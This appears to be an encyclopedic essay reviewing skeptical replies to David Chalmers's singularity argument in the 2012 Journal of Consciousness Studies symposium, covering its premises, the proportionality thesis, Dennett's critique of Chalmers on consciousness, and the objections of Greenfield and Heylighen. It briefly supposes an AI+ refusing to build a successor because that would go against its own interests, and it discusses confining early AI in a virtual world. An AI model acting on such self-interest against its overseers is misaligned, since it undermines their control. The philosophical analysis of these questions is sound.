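# Skeptical replies to David Chalmers's singularity argument in the Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium

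## Chalmers's argument and the symposium on it

The singularity, or intelligence explosion, is a hypothetical rapid rise in intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that such a rise will, within centuries, produce machines far more intelligent than any human unless something prevents it. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the article and, two years later, 26 commentaries on it and a reply by Chalmers.

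Ten of the commentaries were skeptical. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson played the idea down without quite denying it. Seven others rejected it: the AI researchers Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, the philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Their main disagreements with Chalmers are over whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, and whether such machines could then keep producing better ones.

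### The argument in outline

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity will also surpass them at designing machines. Chalmers later put this reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

The premises use three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" means artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

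1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, then absent defeaters AI+ will follow within decades (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, then absent defeaters AI++ will follow within decades (the amplification premise).
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within centuries, give or take an extra one.

Chalmers deliberately kept these time scales loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Showing that Kurzweil's dates are too early therefore does not weaken Chalmers's argument.

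A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as governments banning the research or an AI+ deciding that a more intelligent successor would be against its own interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" covered everything that could stop a singularity. If the brain were too complex for anyone to emulate, that complexity would make a premise false but would not be a defeater. Chalmers admitted that a lack of resources could count as either a defeater or a reason that a premise is false.

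Chalmers also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and dispositions to behave. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind. Under his measure, their objection does not bear on the three premises. Neither does the question of whether the machines are conscious, which takes up most of Dennett's commentary.

### Reaching the human level

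Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The emulation argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways.
2. Before long, humans will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. An emulation of it would be an AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "emulate" to mean simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He supports the first step with biology, since every other organ seems to be a machine of this kind. For the second, he relies on the claim that a simulation can come arbitrarily close to any microphysical process, and on the steady growth of knowledge about biological systems. The third follows from the definitions, because intelligence is a matter of behaviour and an emulation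 reproduces behaviour.

Earlier critics of AI, including Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, argued that the brain does not work like a conventional computer. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer either. If the brain exploits some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that exploits it too. This reply would fail only if something nonphysical helped to drive behaviour and nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that but does not consider the matter settled.

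The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised the worry that evolution's success on Earth was luck. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, the only beings who can ask about it will live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth may be little evidence of how hard it is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom thought they could largely answer this worry. Chalmers was more cautious in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to the commentators, and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The equivalence premise therefore rests mostly on emulation, which is why the objections of Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn and Plotnitsky about what a simulated brain would lack deserve attention.

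### Going beyond it

Chalmers's extension premise relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can refine a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Biological reproduction, the standard method so far, is not obviously extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex would not produce more intelligent babies.

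Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because past a certain point a better emulation is just a more faithful copy of the same brain. This is awkward for the argument, since the best-supported route to AI does not lead to AI+ by itself. Chalmers answers that emulations would help people find another route. Emulated brains could run on fast hardware or work in large groups, and researchers could modify them or learn from them how thinking works. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim, and someone who doubted it could accept the emulation argument in full without accepting that AI would go beyond the human level.

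The amplification premise rests on the proportionality thesis. In the wording of the 2010 article, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ system, AI₁, is 10% more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, then by the thesis AI₁ can design a system, AI₂, that is 10% more intelligent than the best AI₀ could design. AI₂ can do the same in turn. The table starts from a score of 100 and compares these equal proportional gains with a case of diminishing returns that Chalmers also describes, in which the gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on).

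| Generation | Equal gains of 10% | Gains that halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With equal gains, the score passes 100 times its starting value at the 49th generation, while with halving gains it never rises more than about 21% above the start. Both columns begin with the same improvement, so a successful first step from humans to AI+ would not show which pattern later gains would follow.

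Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, for one particular size of gain, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires. He names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and answers that small differences in ability often lead to large differences in what people design. He suggests that Alan Turing's design capacity was not very different from an average person's, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. This one comparison between humans is weak evidence about dozens of generations of machines. In his reply, Chalmers concedes that he has no knockdown argument here, and expresses "mild disappointment" that no commentator focused on the thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad later took up the challenge in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the hypothesis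 depends on growth assumptions with too little support.

The thesis also does not specify how long this takes. If each generation improves on the last by a fraction g and takes T years to build its successor, intelligence after t years is the starting value multiplied by (1 + g)^(t/T), which is ordinary exponential growth. At 10% per generation, the hundredfold increase takes 49 years if each generation takes one year, which fits "within decades", but 245 years if each takes five. To justify the shorter time scale, Chalmers adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain. In his most extreme example, each machine is also twice as fast as its predecessor, so the generations take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physics rules out an endless series of this kind, and his conclusion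 does not require one.

Recent mathematical work supports treating speed as a separate issue. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) studied the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. However quickly the improvements increase, growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If it does, even constant additive improvements can be enough. Ord expects that any period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once the generation time could fall no further. This does not refute Chalmers, who is not committed to infinite growth. But it does mean that "soon after" depends heavily on how quickly one machine can build the next, which the proportionality thesis does not cover.

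The first version of the argument relies on intelligence being a single quantity that can be compared across very different systems. Many researchers doubt that such a quantity exists, so Chalmers gives a second version without it. Suppose that systems with more of some capacity, such as programming ability, can create systems with proportionately more of it again, and that humans can start the process. Then, absent defeaters, that capacity will explode, and so will any other capacity that rises with it. It remains to be shown that the abilities people care about rise with programming ability. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, and calls the extent of the correlation an open question.

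### The symposium

Chalmers presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and then at the ninth biennial Tucson conference on consciousness. The conference programme, *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (Center for Consciousness Studies, 2010), lists his keynote for 15 April and the closing "End-of-Consciousness" party for 17 April. Uziel Awret recalls in *Introduction* (2012) that he and Chalmers agreed at the party that the talk would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret, who taught physics in Washington, D.C., became the guest editor and wanted responses from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, futurists and science fiction writers.

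The commentaries filled two issues in 2012, volume 19, numbers 1–2 and 7–8, with thirteen in each. Of the skeptics, Dennett, Greenfield, Hanson, Heylighen and McDermott appeared in the earlier issue, and Aleksander, Bringsjord, Nunn, Plotnitsky and Prinz in the later one. Awret (2016) reprinted the commentaries from both issues, together with Chalmers's target article, in *The Singularity*, a book from the journal's publisher, Imprint Academic.

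In his reply, Chalmers sorted the 26 articles by attitude. He counted four as firmly in favour, meaning that their authors think a singularity likely. These were by Kurzweil, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the physicist Frank Tipler. About eleven more leaned that way or discussed the possibility sympathetically. Dennett, Hanson and Prinz were mildly skeptical, and about seven others were skeptical outright. The groups add up to 25 because Chalmers did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness in simulated worlds.

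These numbers shouldn't be read as a poll, because the contributors either accepted an invitation or sent something in, and many of the sympathetic ones wrote about other matters, such as personal identity or how to keep a powerful AI confined. Chalmers sorted the articles by topic and counted about twelve that dealt mainly with whether there will be a singularity, or AI at all, which is the question the three premises address. Skeptics wrote eight of those twelve, counting Prinz along with the seven outright skeptics.

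Chalmers judged that only three of the seven outright skeptics, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky, engaged his arguments in detail. He said that Aleksander, Greenfield, Heylighen and Nunn expressed doubts without really doing so, and that the three milder skeptics engaged "at least a little". Chalmers is a party to the dispute, and the editor, Awret, gives a different account. Awret describes Greenfield as denying the first two steps of the emulation argument, that the brain is a machine and that anyone will be able to emulate it. He also reports Aleksander as arguing that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity, which is an objection to the proportionality thesis. However, Awret was fitting each commentary into a synopsis of Chalmers's article, so he may have made the commentaries match its arguments more closely than they do.

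## Dennett on the singularity and on Chalmers's view of consciousness

Daniel Dennett, who directed the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University, argued for decades that the ordinary methods of science can explain consciousness completely. Chalmers is the best-known philosopher to argue that they cannot. Dennett opens his ten-page commentary, *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), by praising the clarity and fairness of Chalmers's 2010 target article. He then compares the article to a detective story, "a cunningly devised intellectual trap" whose solution comes only at the end. Dennett thinks the article appears to be about the singularity but is really about Chalmers's view of consciousness.

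Chalmers called this a misreading because his views on consciousness play only a marginal role in the article. He is right as far as the three premises go, since they concern only behaviour.

### Dependence on the internet

Dennett writes little about the singularity itself. He says the first thirty-odd pages of Chalmers's article did not change his mind, and he calls thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime". In his view, it distracts from a much more serious threat that is already present, which is that people are becoming enslaved by the internet. In a comment on lukeprog's LessWrong post *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (2012), Wei Dai quoted this passage and complained that Dennett had dismissed the singularity without really saying why.

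Chalmers replied to Dennett together with McDermott, who had made a similar remark about other dangers. He argued that a topic can be important even if another is more important. If there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands free to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge whether it would without first doing a good deal of it.

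This refutes the inference, but Dennett also claimed that one subject deflects attention from the other, which is a factual matter that logic alone cannot settle. If the people who worry about superintelligence would otherwise have been making the internet more robust, he would have a point. But Chalmers was asking for only a hundred people, about one in 70 million of the world's population in 2012. To show that even this was too many, Dennett needed to argue that the chance of a singularity is far below 1%, and he did not.

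### Measuring intelligence

Chalmers found only one concrete objection to the singularity argument in Dennett's commentary. Dennett holds that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that a human-centred measure will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He added that the argument may also hold for a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise.

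The choice of measure causes more trouble than this short reply suggests. In the target article, Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. For example, the machines that gain 10% with each generation go from 100 to 10,672 in 49 generations on the original scale. If researchers recorded the base-10 logarithm of each score instead, the same machines would only go from 2 to about 4. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. Those are human judgements, so Dennett was right that a human standard enters the argument.

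Chalmers's second version of the argument, which replaces general intelligence with a self-amplifying capacity such as programming ability, helps to some extent. It requires the abilities people care about to rise with that capacity, but only in some type of machine that people can build, not in every possible machine. The link can also be indirect. For example, better designers may not be happier, but they may be better at creating happy systems.

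The second version addresses the objection that "intelligence" doesn't name a single thing. It answers Dennett only in part, because whether programming ability grows "proportionately" still depends on how one scores programming. But his remaining objection concerns how to describe the growth. A machine that surpassed humans as much as humans surpass mice would transform the world however we measured its intelligence, and a problem with the measure gives no reason to think that nobody will build one. Chalmers was therefore justified in saying that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

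### Two questions about consciousness

The rest of the commentary concerns the further-fact view, which Chalmers holds. On this view, knowing every physical fact about a system would not be enough to work out whether it was conscious or what its experience was like. The standard illustration is the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about the physical processes behind colour vision, but not what it is like to see red.

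Dennett is a type-A materialist, meaning he denies any gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. Type-B materialists accept the gap but hold that consciousness is entirely physical. Chalmers accepts the gap and believes that consciousness involves nonphysical properties, a view called property dualism. He notes that most materialist philosophers are type-B, so Dennett was in a minority even among materialists.

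What sort of system can be conscious is a separate question. Functionalists say that the right organisation is enough, whether the parts are neurons or chips. Biological theorists say that only living tissue will do. Chalmers is a functionalist in this sense, and he had met people who found it puzzling that a dualist should be so friendly to conscious machines. His classification shows how the answers can come apart:

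| | Would a silicon duplicate of a conscious brain be conscious? | Do the physical facts leave a gap in knowledge? | Does consciousness involve anything nonphysical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dennett | Yes | No | No |
| Ned Block | Probably not | Yes | No |
| David Chalmers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995) argues for functionalism with a thought experiment in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Chalmers starts by assuming what he wants to refute, that a silicon system, which he calls Robot, could have exactly the same organisation as his brain and yet feel nothing.

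Suppose that surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals for the chip and convert its output back, so the neighbouring neurons receive the same signals the original neuron would have sent. Next the surgeons replace two adjacent neurons, and the two chips communicate directly. They continue until no neurons remain, and the result is a copy of Robot. His behaviour never changes during the process because each chip does what its neuron did.

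If Robot feels nothing, then experience must disappear somewhere in the series. If it disappears all at once, then replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would end a whole field of experience. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law that includes such a jump.

Suppose instead that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through this process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. He reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. People who deny their own blindness do make mistakes on that scale, but unlike Joe, they have a damaged ability to form beliefs.

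John Searle had instead imagined that the patient in such a case would realise in horror that they were going blind, while hearing their own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be this new belief, because the surviving neurons are doing what they always did, and so are the chips.

The fading argument leaves open whether the silicon version would have the same experiences. It might see blue where the original saw red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten steps. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. If engineers installed the chips for that step as a backup circuit beside the neurons, with a switch between the two, each flip would change the person's experience of the apple on the desk from red to blue or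 back again. Yet the person would notice nothing, because the organisation of the brain stays the same. Chalmers calls this scenario dancing qualia and thinks it even less credible than Joe's.

Chalmers does not offer either argument as a proof. He says that both scenarios may be logically possible but are implausible as accounts of what would actually happen. He also allows that the surgery may never be practical, which is Greenfield's complaint about neuron substitution. His arguments still have a weakness, because all the evidence that rational beings are roughly right about their own experience comes from creatures with biological brains. A biological theorist can therefore say that the rule would break down when chips replace neurons. Dennett could not use that reply, since he agreed with Chalmers that the material does not matter.

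### The dispute over type-A materialism

According to Chalmers, Dennett likes both arguments and wonders why they do not make Chalmers a type-A materialist. Awret reports the challenge more strongly, as a claim that Chalmers's own work on gradual replacement shows that the further-fact view is unfounded. The challenge is reasonable, because the arguments depend on a very close connection between what a creature experiences and what it judges and does. A reader who accepts that connection may well wonder what further fact is left.

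Chalmers answers that fading and dancing qualia, however strange, are not logically impossible. Even if they were, he adds, the thought experiment would show only that if either a brain or its silicon duplicate is conscious, so is the other. It would not show whether anyone could work out from the physical facts that either of them is conscious. He summarizes the point as "type-A materialism in, type-A materialism out; epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out", meaning that any gap for brains is equally large for chips, and if brains have none, neither do chips.

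Dennett also held that philosophers should not take mere logical possibilities seriously. Chalmers disagreed, because he uses such possibilities to distinguish type-A from type-B materialism. If a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person with no experience, is logically possible, then the physical facts do not settle who is conscious. But he pointed out that this gap between the physical facts and consciousness can be described without zombies. Ray Kurzweil thinks there is a gap, even though he dismisses zombies as scientifically irrelevant because nobody could observe the difference between a zombie and a conscious person.

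Chalmers is right about what the thought experiment shows, and Dennett's challenge does not show that he is inconsistent. It does reveal a disadvantage of the further-fact view. A type-A materialist expects experience and judgement to correspond, because on that view there is nothing in experience beyond what the brain does. Chalmers has to say that they could logically fail to correspond and that a law of nature prevents this. Many laws of nature rule out things that are logically possible, and he compares this one with the law of gravity, but his view still needs one more basic law than Dennett's.

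Towards the end, Dennett offers seven psychological explanations for why Chalmers resists. Chalmers sums them up as "faith, fame, Freud, and so on" and calls them hopeless, because many people inside and outside philosophy, including Kurzweil and the psychologist Steven Pinker, believe in the gap for the same reasons he does. Facts about one man's ambitions or upbringing cannot explain a belief that so many others share. He does allow that a deeper analysis might uncover a subtle illusion that affects huge numbers of intelligent people, and says that Dennett has attempted this in more serious moments. That would be a much stronger argument, because if psychologists could fully explain why people believe in the gap without supposing that it exists, the belief would lose much of its support.

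Chalmers also accuses Dennett of misquoting him as saying that there is no point in presenting him with counterarguments, because none could shake his intuition. Chalmers replies that he very much likes counterarguments, but that they must not assume their conclusions. He thinks Dennett's do, both here and in a 1995 paper that Chalmers had already answered.

The charge of circularity is fair, but it applies to both Dennett and Chalmers. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997), Chalmers separates the "easy" problems, such as how the brain discriminates between stimuli and reports on its own states, from the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with experience. Explaining how the brain performs a function solves an easy problem but, for Chalmers, always leaves a further question about experience. Dennett thought that this question would disappear once scientists had solved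 the easy problems. Treating consciousness as a set of functions from the start assumes that Dennett is right, just as starting from the claim that functions leave something unexplained assumes that Chalmers is. Chalmers therefore has the better of the exchange on neuron replacement, but this doesn't settle whether there is a gap between function and experience.

### What Dennett feared instead

Dennett returned to the singularity in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), an essay for the online magazine Edge. He compared the idea to an urban legend because it combines a certain scientific plausibility with a thrilling punch line, and he listed Chalmers among its "illustrious converts", along with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He still considered it a distraction, but the danger that concerned him was now mainly AI itself rather than the internet, as it had been in 2012. He warned of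 "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Dennett expected this to happen through a series of sensible decisions. People use a calculator when it is faster than doing long arithmetic by hand, and satellite navigation when it is more reliable than reading a map. If a machine diagnoses illness better than any doctor, doctors will have a moral duty to use it, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this provided that people kept their own skills and did not credit the machines with more understanding than the machines had, but he doubted that people would do either.

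Dennett and Chalmers discussed the subject in Brooklyn in March 2019, before an audience of more than 1,200. In the transcript, Brockman's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019), Dennett agrees that conscious AI is possible in principle, since humans are themselves "robots made of robots made of robots", but he says "we're not going to see it". He compares it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will build because it would cost too much and serve no good purpose. He argues that the world already has plenty of conscious agents and that people need intelligent tools. He opposes making artificial colleagues, which could not take moral responsibility for their decisions and which their owners could back up and restore at will.

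This does not contradict Chalmers's argument. If people could build such machines and chose not to, their choice would be what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater, which his conclusion allows for. Dennett said he disagreed with almost nothing in Chalmers's opening remarks. They differed over whether people would hold back. Chalmers expected commercial and military pressure to take humans out of the loop, and pointed to Tesla, whose cars at first only displayed a route and later followed it on motorways by themselves. Dennett replied that if this was inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed".

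Dennett took some comfort from how hard it would be to build an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that Watson, IBM's question-answering system, was a fraction of one percent of such an AI, and that turning it into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work. He also said that deep-learning systems did not yet have "an architecture that's anything like an agent with its own goals".

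That description is now out of date. AI agents take a goal, plan the steps and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. Dennett's estimate of the effort may have been right, since a thousand engineers put in ten person-centuries every year, but he was wrong to find it reassuring. Chalmers was also too cautious. He said in Brooklyn that human-level general intelligence would not arrive within twenty years, nor superintelligence within fifty. Neither period has ended, but the twenty-year forecast already looks too slow. Chalmers was right about the pressure to build agents, and Dennett's hope that people would build only tools has not been met.

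Dennett's prediction that nobody will see conscious AI is harder to check. Dennett thought the special feature of human consciousness was the ability to examine one's own internal states, then to examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. Chalmers said he would give most weight to talking with a machine about its experiences, unless it had learned from a guidebook how to talk like a human. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about experience, so by Chalmers's condition their fluency on the subject is weak evidence that they are conscious.

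Dennett worried more about machines that only seem conscious. He had worked with the roboticist Rodney Brooks on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT whose eyes followed visitors across the room. When one of Dennett's teaching assistants shook its hand, she screamed "It's alive!", although the arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to the body. He predicted that people would readily believe that robots are conscious and would be hard to persuade otherwise. He expected the pressure to be greatest in elderly care, where companies would profit from selling imitation companions to lonely people.

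Dennett applied this worry to chatbots in "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in May 2023, eleven months before his death. He called AI systems that pass for human the most dangerous artefacts in human history. He wanted governments to punish those who make them or pass them off as real, as they punish people who counterfeit money.

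## Greenfield, Heylighen, Nunn and Plotnitsky on what a simulated brain would lack

Unlike Chalmers and Dennett, Susan Greenfield, a neuroscientist in Oxford's pharmacology department, doubted that a machine could in principle do what a brain does. In *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012), she offered "some reality checks" on his philosophical arguments, organised around the three questions that close his article: whether there will be a singularity, how people should negotiate it, and how they could find a place in the world that followed.

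Greenfield complained, wrongly, that Chalmers never defines "singularity". Chalmers answered in a footnote that he defines it in his first sentence, but there he only asks what happens when machines become more intelligent than humans. He gives the definition in the next two sentences, where he describes an explosion to ever-greater intelligence and says that it is usually called the "singularity". Two pages later he distinguishes this meaning from a looser one, in which technology changes so fast that nobody can predict the consequences, and from a stricter one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He says he will use the word only for the intelligence explosion.

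### Neurons that change with use

Her more serious objection concerns plasticity, the way neurons change as they are used. A mechanic replacing a fuel pump needs to know only what the pump does, because its function stays the same, whereas a neuron may respond differently after a person learns to play the piano. Greenfield concluded that neurons are not fixed components, and that a simulation would have to include all the chemical and biochemical machinery behind their plasticity and sensitivity.

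Chalmers accepts the requirement but denies that it is an obstacle in principle. A simulation can include the way neurons adapt as well as what they do at a given moment, and he calls the extra detail a difference in degree rather than in kind. In a simple model of learning, for example, a program stores the strength of each connection as a number and raises it whenever the two connected cells fire together. If a connection starts at 0.50 and each joint firing adds 0.01, it reaches 0.70 after twenty firings. The simulated neuron has changed with use, although the program's rules have stayed the same.

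Differences in degree can still be enormous. If the chemistry of each connection takes a thousand numbers to describe instead of one, computing power has to double about ten times to cover the difference. That takes twenty years if the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, and a century if it doubles every ten. Either delay fits within the "centuries" in Chalmers's premise, so extra detail of this sort does not threaten it. Finding the rules for how the chemistry changes each kind of cell is harder, because biologists have to discover them and faster computers will not do that for them. Greenfield's objection is a good reason to distrust short timetables for emulation, but Chalmers had not offered one.

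Greenfield also criticised the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with chips one at a time. Awret reports that she found the scenario logical and plausible as a concept, but "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality. Chalmers requires each chip to do whatever its neuron would have done, including changing over time, so plasticity does not make the scenario incoherent.

The complaint is stronger against gradual uploading. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from the 2010 article, Chalmers writes that humans who hope to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core, either piece by piece or by loading a brain scan into a computer. Surgeons replacing a brain piece by piece could not work from a single snapshot, since the remaining neurons would keep changing during the operation. But the emulation argument does not need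 this surgery, so the first premise would not be affected if the surgery proved impossible.

### The claim that the brain does not compute

According to Awret, Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational. Chalmers does not mention this in his direct reply to her, where he treats her objection as being about how difficult uploading would be. Someone who read only that reply might think he had missed the point.

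Chalmers answers this objection in the target article, where he replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that an AI need not be "a computational system at all". A non-computational brain could still be a machine in his sense, a system of law-governed parts. Greenfield would therefore need to show that something in the brain is not governed by natural law, and plasticity is not evidence of that.

Whether Chalmers's answer also protects the second step, that people will be able to emulate the brain, depends on what "non-computational" means. If it means only that the brain does not work by running a program, that doesn't rule out emulation, since meteorologists simulate thunderstorms, which don't run programs either. If it means that no program could even approximate what the brain does, that would be a difficulty for Chalmers, because he supports the second step with the claim that simulations can come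 arbitrarily close to any microphysical process. The facts about plasticity and chemistry support only the weaker claim, that the brain does not run a program.

If the stronger claim, that the brain's processes are non-computational, were true, Chalmers would fall back on building a device that used the same processes. This might save his first premise, equivalence, but it would weaken the support for his conclusion. Nobody could upload a brain to an ordinary computer. He also could not assume that the new devices would run much faster than brains, which is his reason for expecting superintelligence within decades of AI+. And if living tissue were the only material that worked, the devices could face the limits of speed, and perhaps of architecture, that he expects for enhanced brains with a biological core.

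### Understanding and wisdom

According to Awret's summary, Greenfield also held that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. Chalmers groups her with Heylighen and Nunn, who also thought that intelligence is more than information processing, and replies that his argument never equated intelligence with information processing. He says its premises still hold if intelligence is defined as understanding. Emulation and evolution give reason to expect machines with human-level understanding. People could then extend the method that produced those machines to build systems that understood more, and these could create systems with still greater understanding.

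The step from emulating a brain to having an AI follows from Chalmers's definitions if understanding is an ability, such as explaining why a bridge collapsed or applying an old idea to a new problem. An emulation that reproduced a person's behaviour would have those abilities. But Greenfield tied understanding to consciousness. On her view, an unconscious emulation could explain the collapse perfectly without understanding anything, so the step would no longer follow. Chalmers would have to add his functionalism about consciousness, which many philosophers reject and which he had deliberately kept out of the premises.

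Chalmers does better to rely on his behavioural measure of intelligence. Greenfield can then reserve the word "understanding" for conscious beings without affecting the premises of his argument.

Wisdom is a harder case, because a lack of it would probably show in a machine's behavior. Chalmers concedes part of the point in the target article, where he says that intelligence, on some measures, may correlate much more closely with a capacity to calculate than with a capacity for wisdom. An explosion in intelligence might then leave wisdom far behind, which is a good reason to fear a singularity but no reason to think one impossible.

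Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness requires biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a position close to Greenfield's in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation is not enough to produce it. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the field's current path but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He made a similar case for general readers in *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, which won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize.

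The philosopher Tom McClelland argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) that those who think biology is essential to consciousness and those who think the right functions are enough both overestimate what the evidence shows, and that only agnosticism is justified. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly writes in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that experts do not know whether the most advanced AI systems will soon be conscious. If McClelland and Schwitzgebel are right, Greenfield's view of consciousness may be true, but she was not entitled to offer it as a check from established science. Seth treats the intelligence and consciousness of AI systems as separate questions, so a reader could accept everything he says and still accept Chalmers's three premises.

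### Bodies, surroundings and culture

Francis Heylighen directed a research group on evolution, complexity and cognition at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he argued against Chalmers that intelligence grows from a rich and continuous exchange between a body and the world around it. As Awret describes his position, the brain does more than process symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. Heylighen did not believe anyone could successfully simulate the human senses, which hundreds of millions of years of evolution have sharpened. He also thought an intelligent system needs values, which develop through the same kind of contact with the world.

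Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to take the form of a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies, rather than a single machine that improves itself in isolation.

Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can include them. They could put an AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. Emulating the environment too would take more computing resources but would not otherwise change the argument. He gives the same answer about values. The only reason he finds in Heylighen for thinking an AI would lack them is that they require a rich environment.

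This succeeds as a defence of the first premise, but it is harder to reconcile with another part of Chalmers's article, where he considers confining the first AI systems to a virtual world so that they cannot affect the real one. Heylighen objected that confinement would greatly reduce what such a system could do. A detailed enough virtual world might solve the problem, but somebody would have to build it. A robot in the real world would be easier to provide with rich surroundings but harder to contain.

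The Global Brain also overlaps with Chalmers's argument. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark had argued in 1998 that the tools and surroundings people think with can be part of their minds. In the target article, Chalmers suggested that a brain in an ever more sophisticated environment could far exceed an unaided one, and he counted technologically extended minds as artificial. In his reply, he defined a singularity in terms of "systems" rather than "machines" so that it would cover an explosion among enhanced humans. A network of people and computers that could design a better network might therefore fit this definition. But Heylighen and Chalmers differed over whether humans would remain essential to it, since Chalmers expected wholly nonbiological systems to overtake any system with a biological core.

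Heylighen's 2012 description of AI programs as passive systems that answer people's questions was fair at the time but is now out of date. Today's AI agents write a program, run it, read the error message, change the code and try again. Their developers did not have to repeat the evolution of human values to get them to do this. Most of these agents have no body, and their success at intellectual work is strong evidence against the view that such work requires one.

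The weaker thesis that intelligence needs a rich supply of material from outside survives. These systems can serve as examples, because they learned from an enormous body of human writing and still depend on people, websites and other programs. But this version of his thesis is no objection to Chalmers, who never claimed that an AI would have to invent everything for itself.

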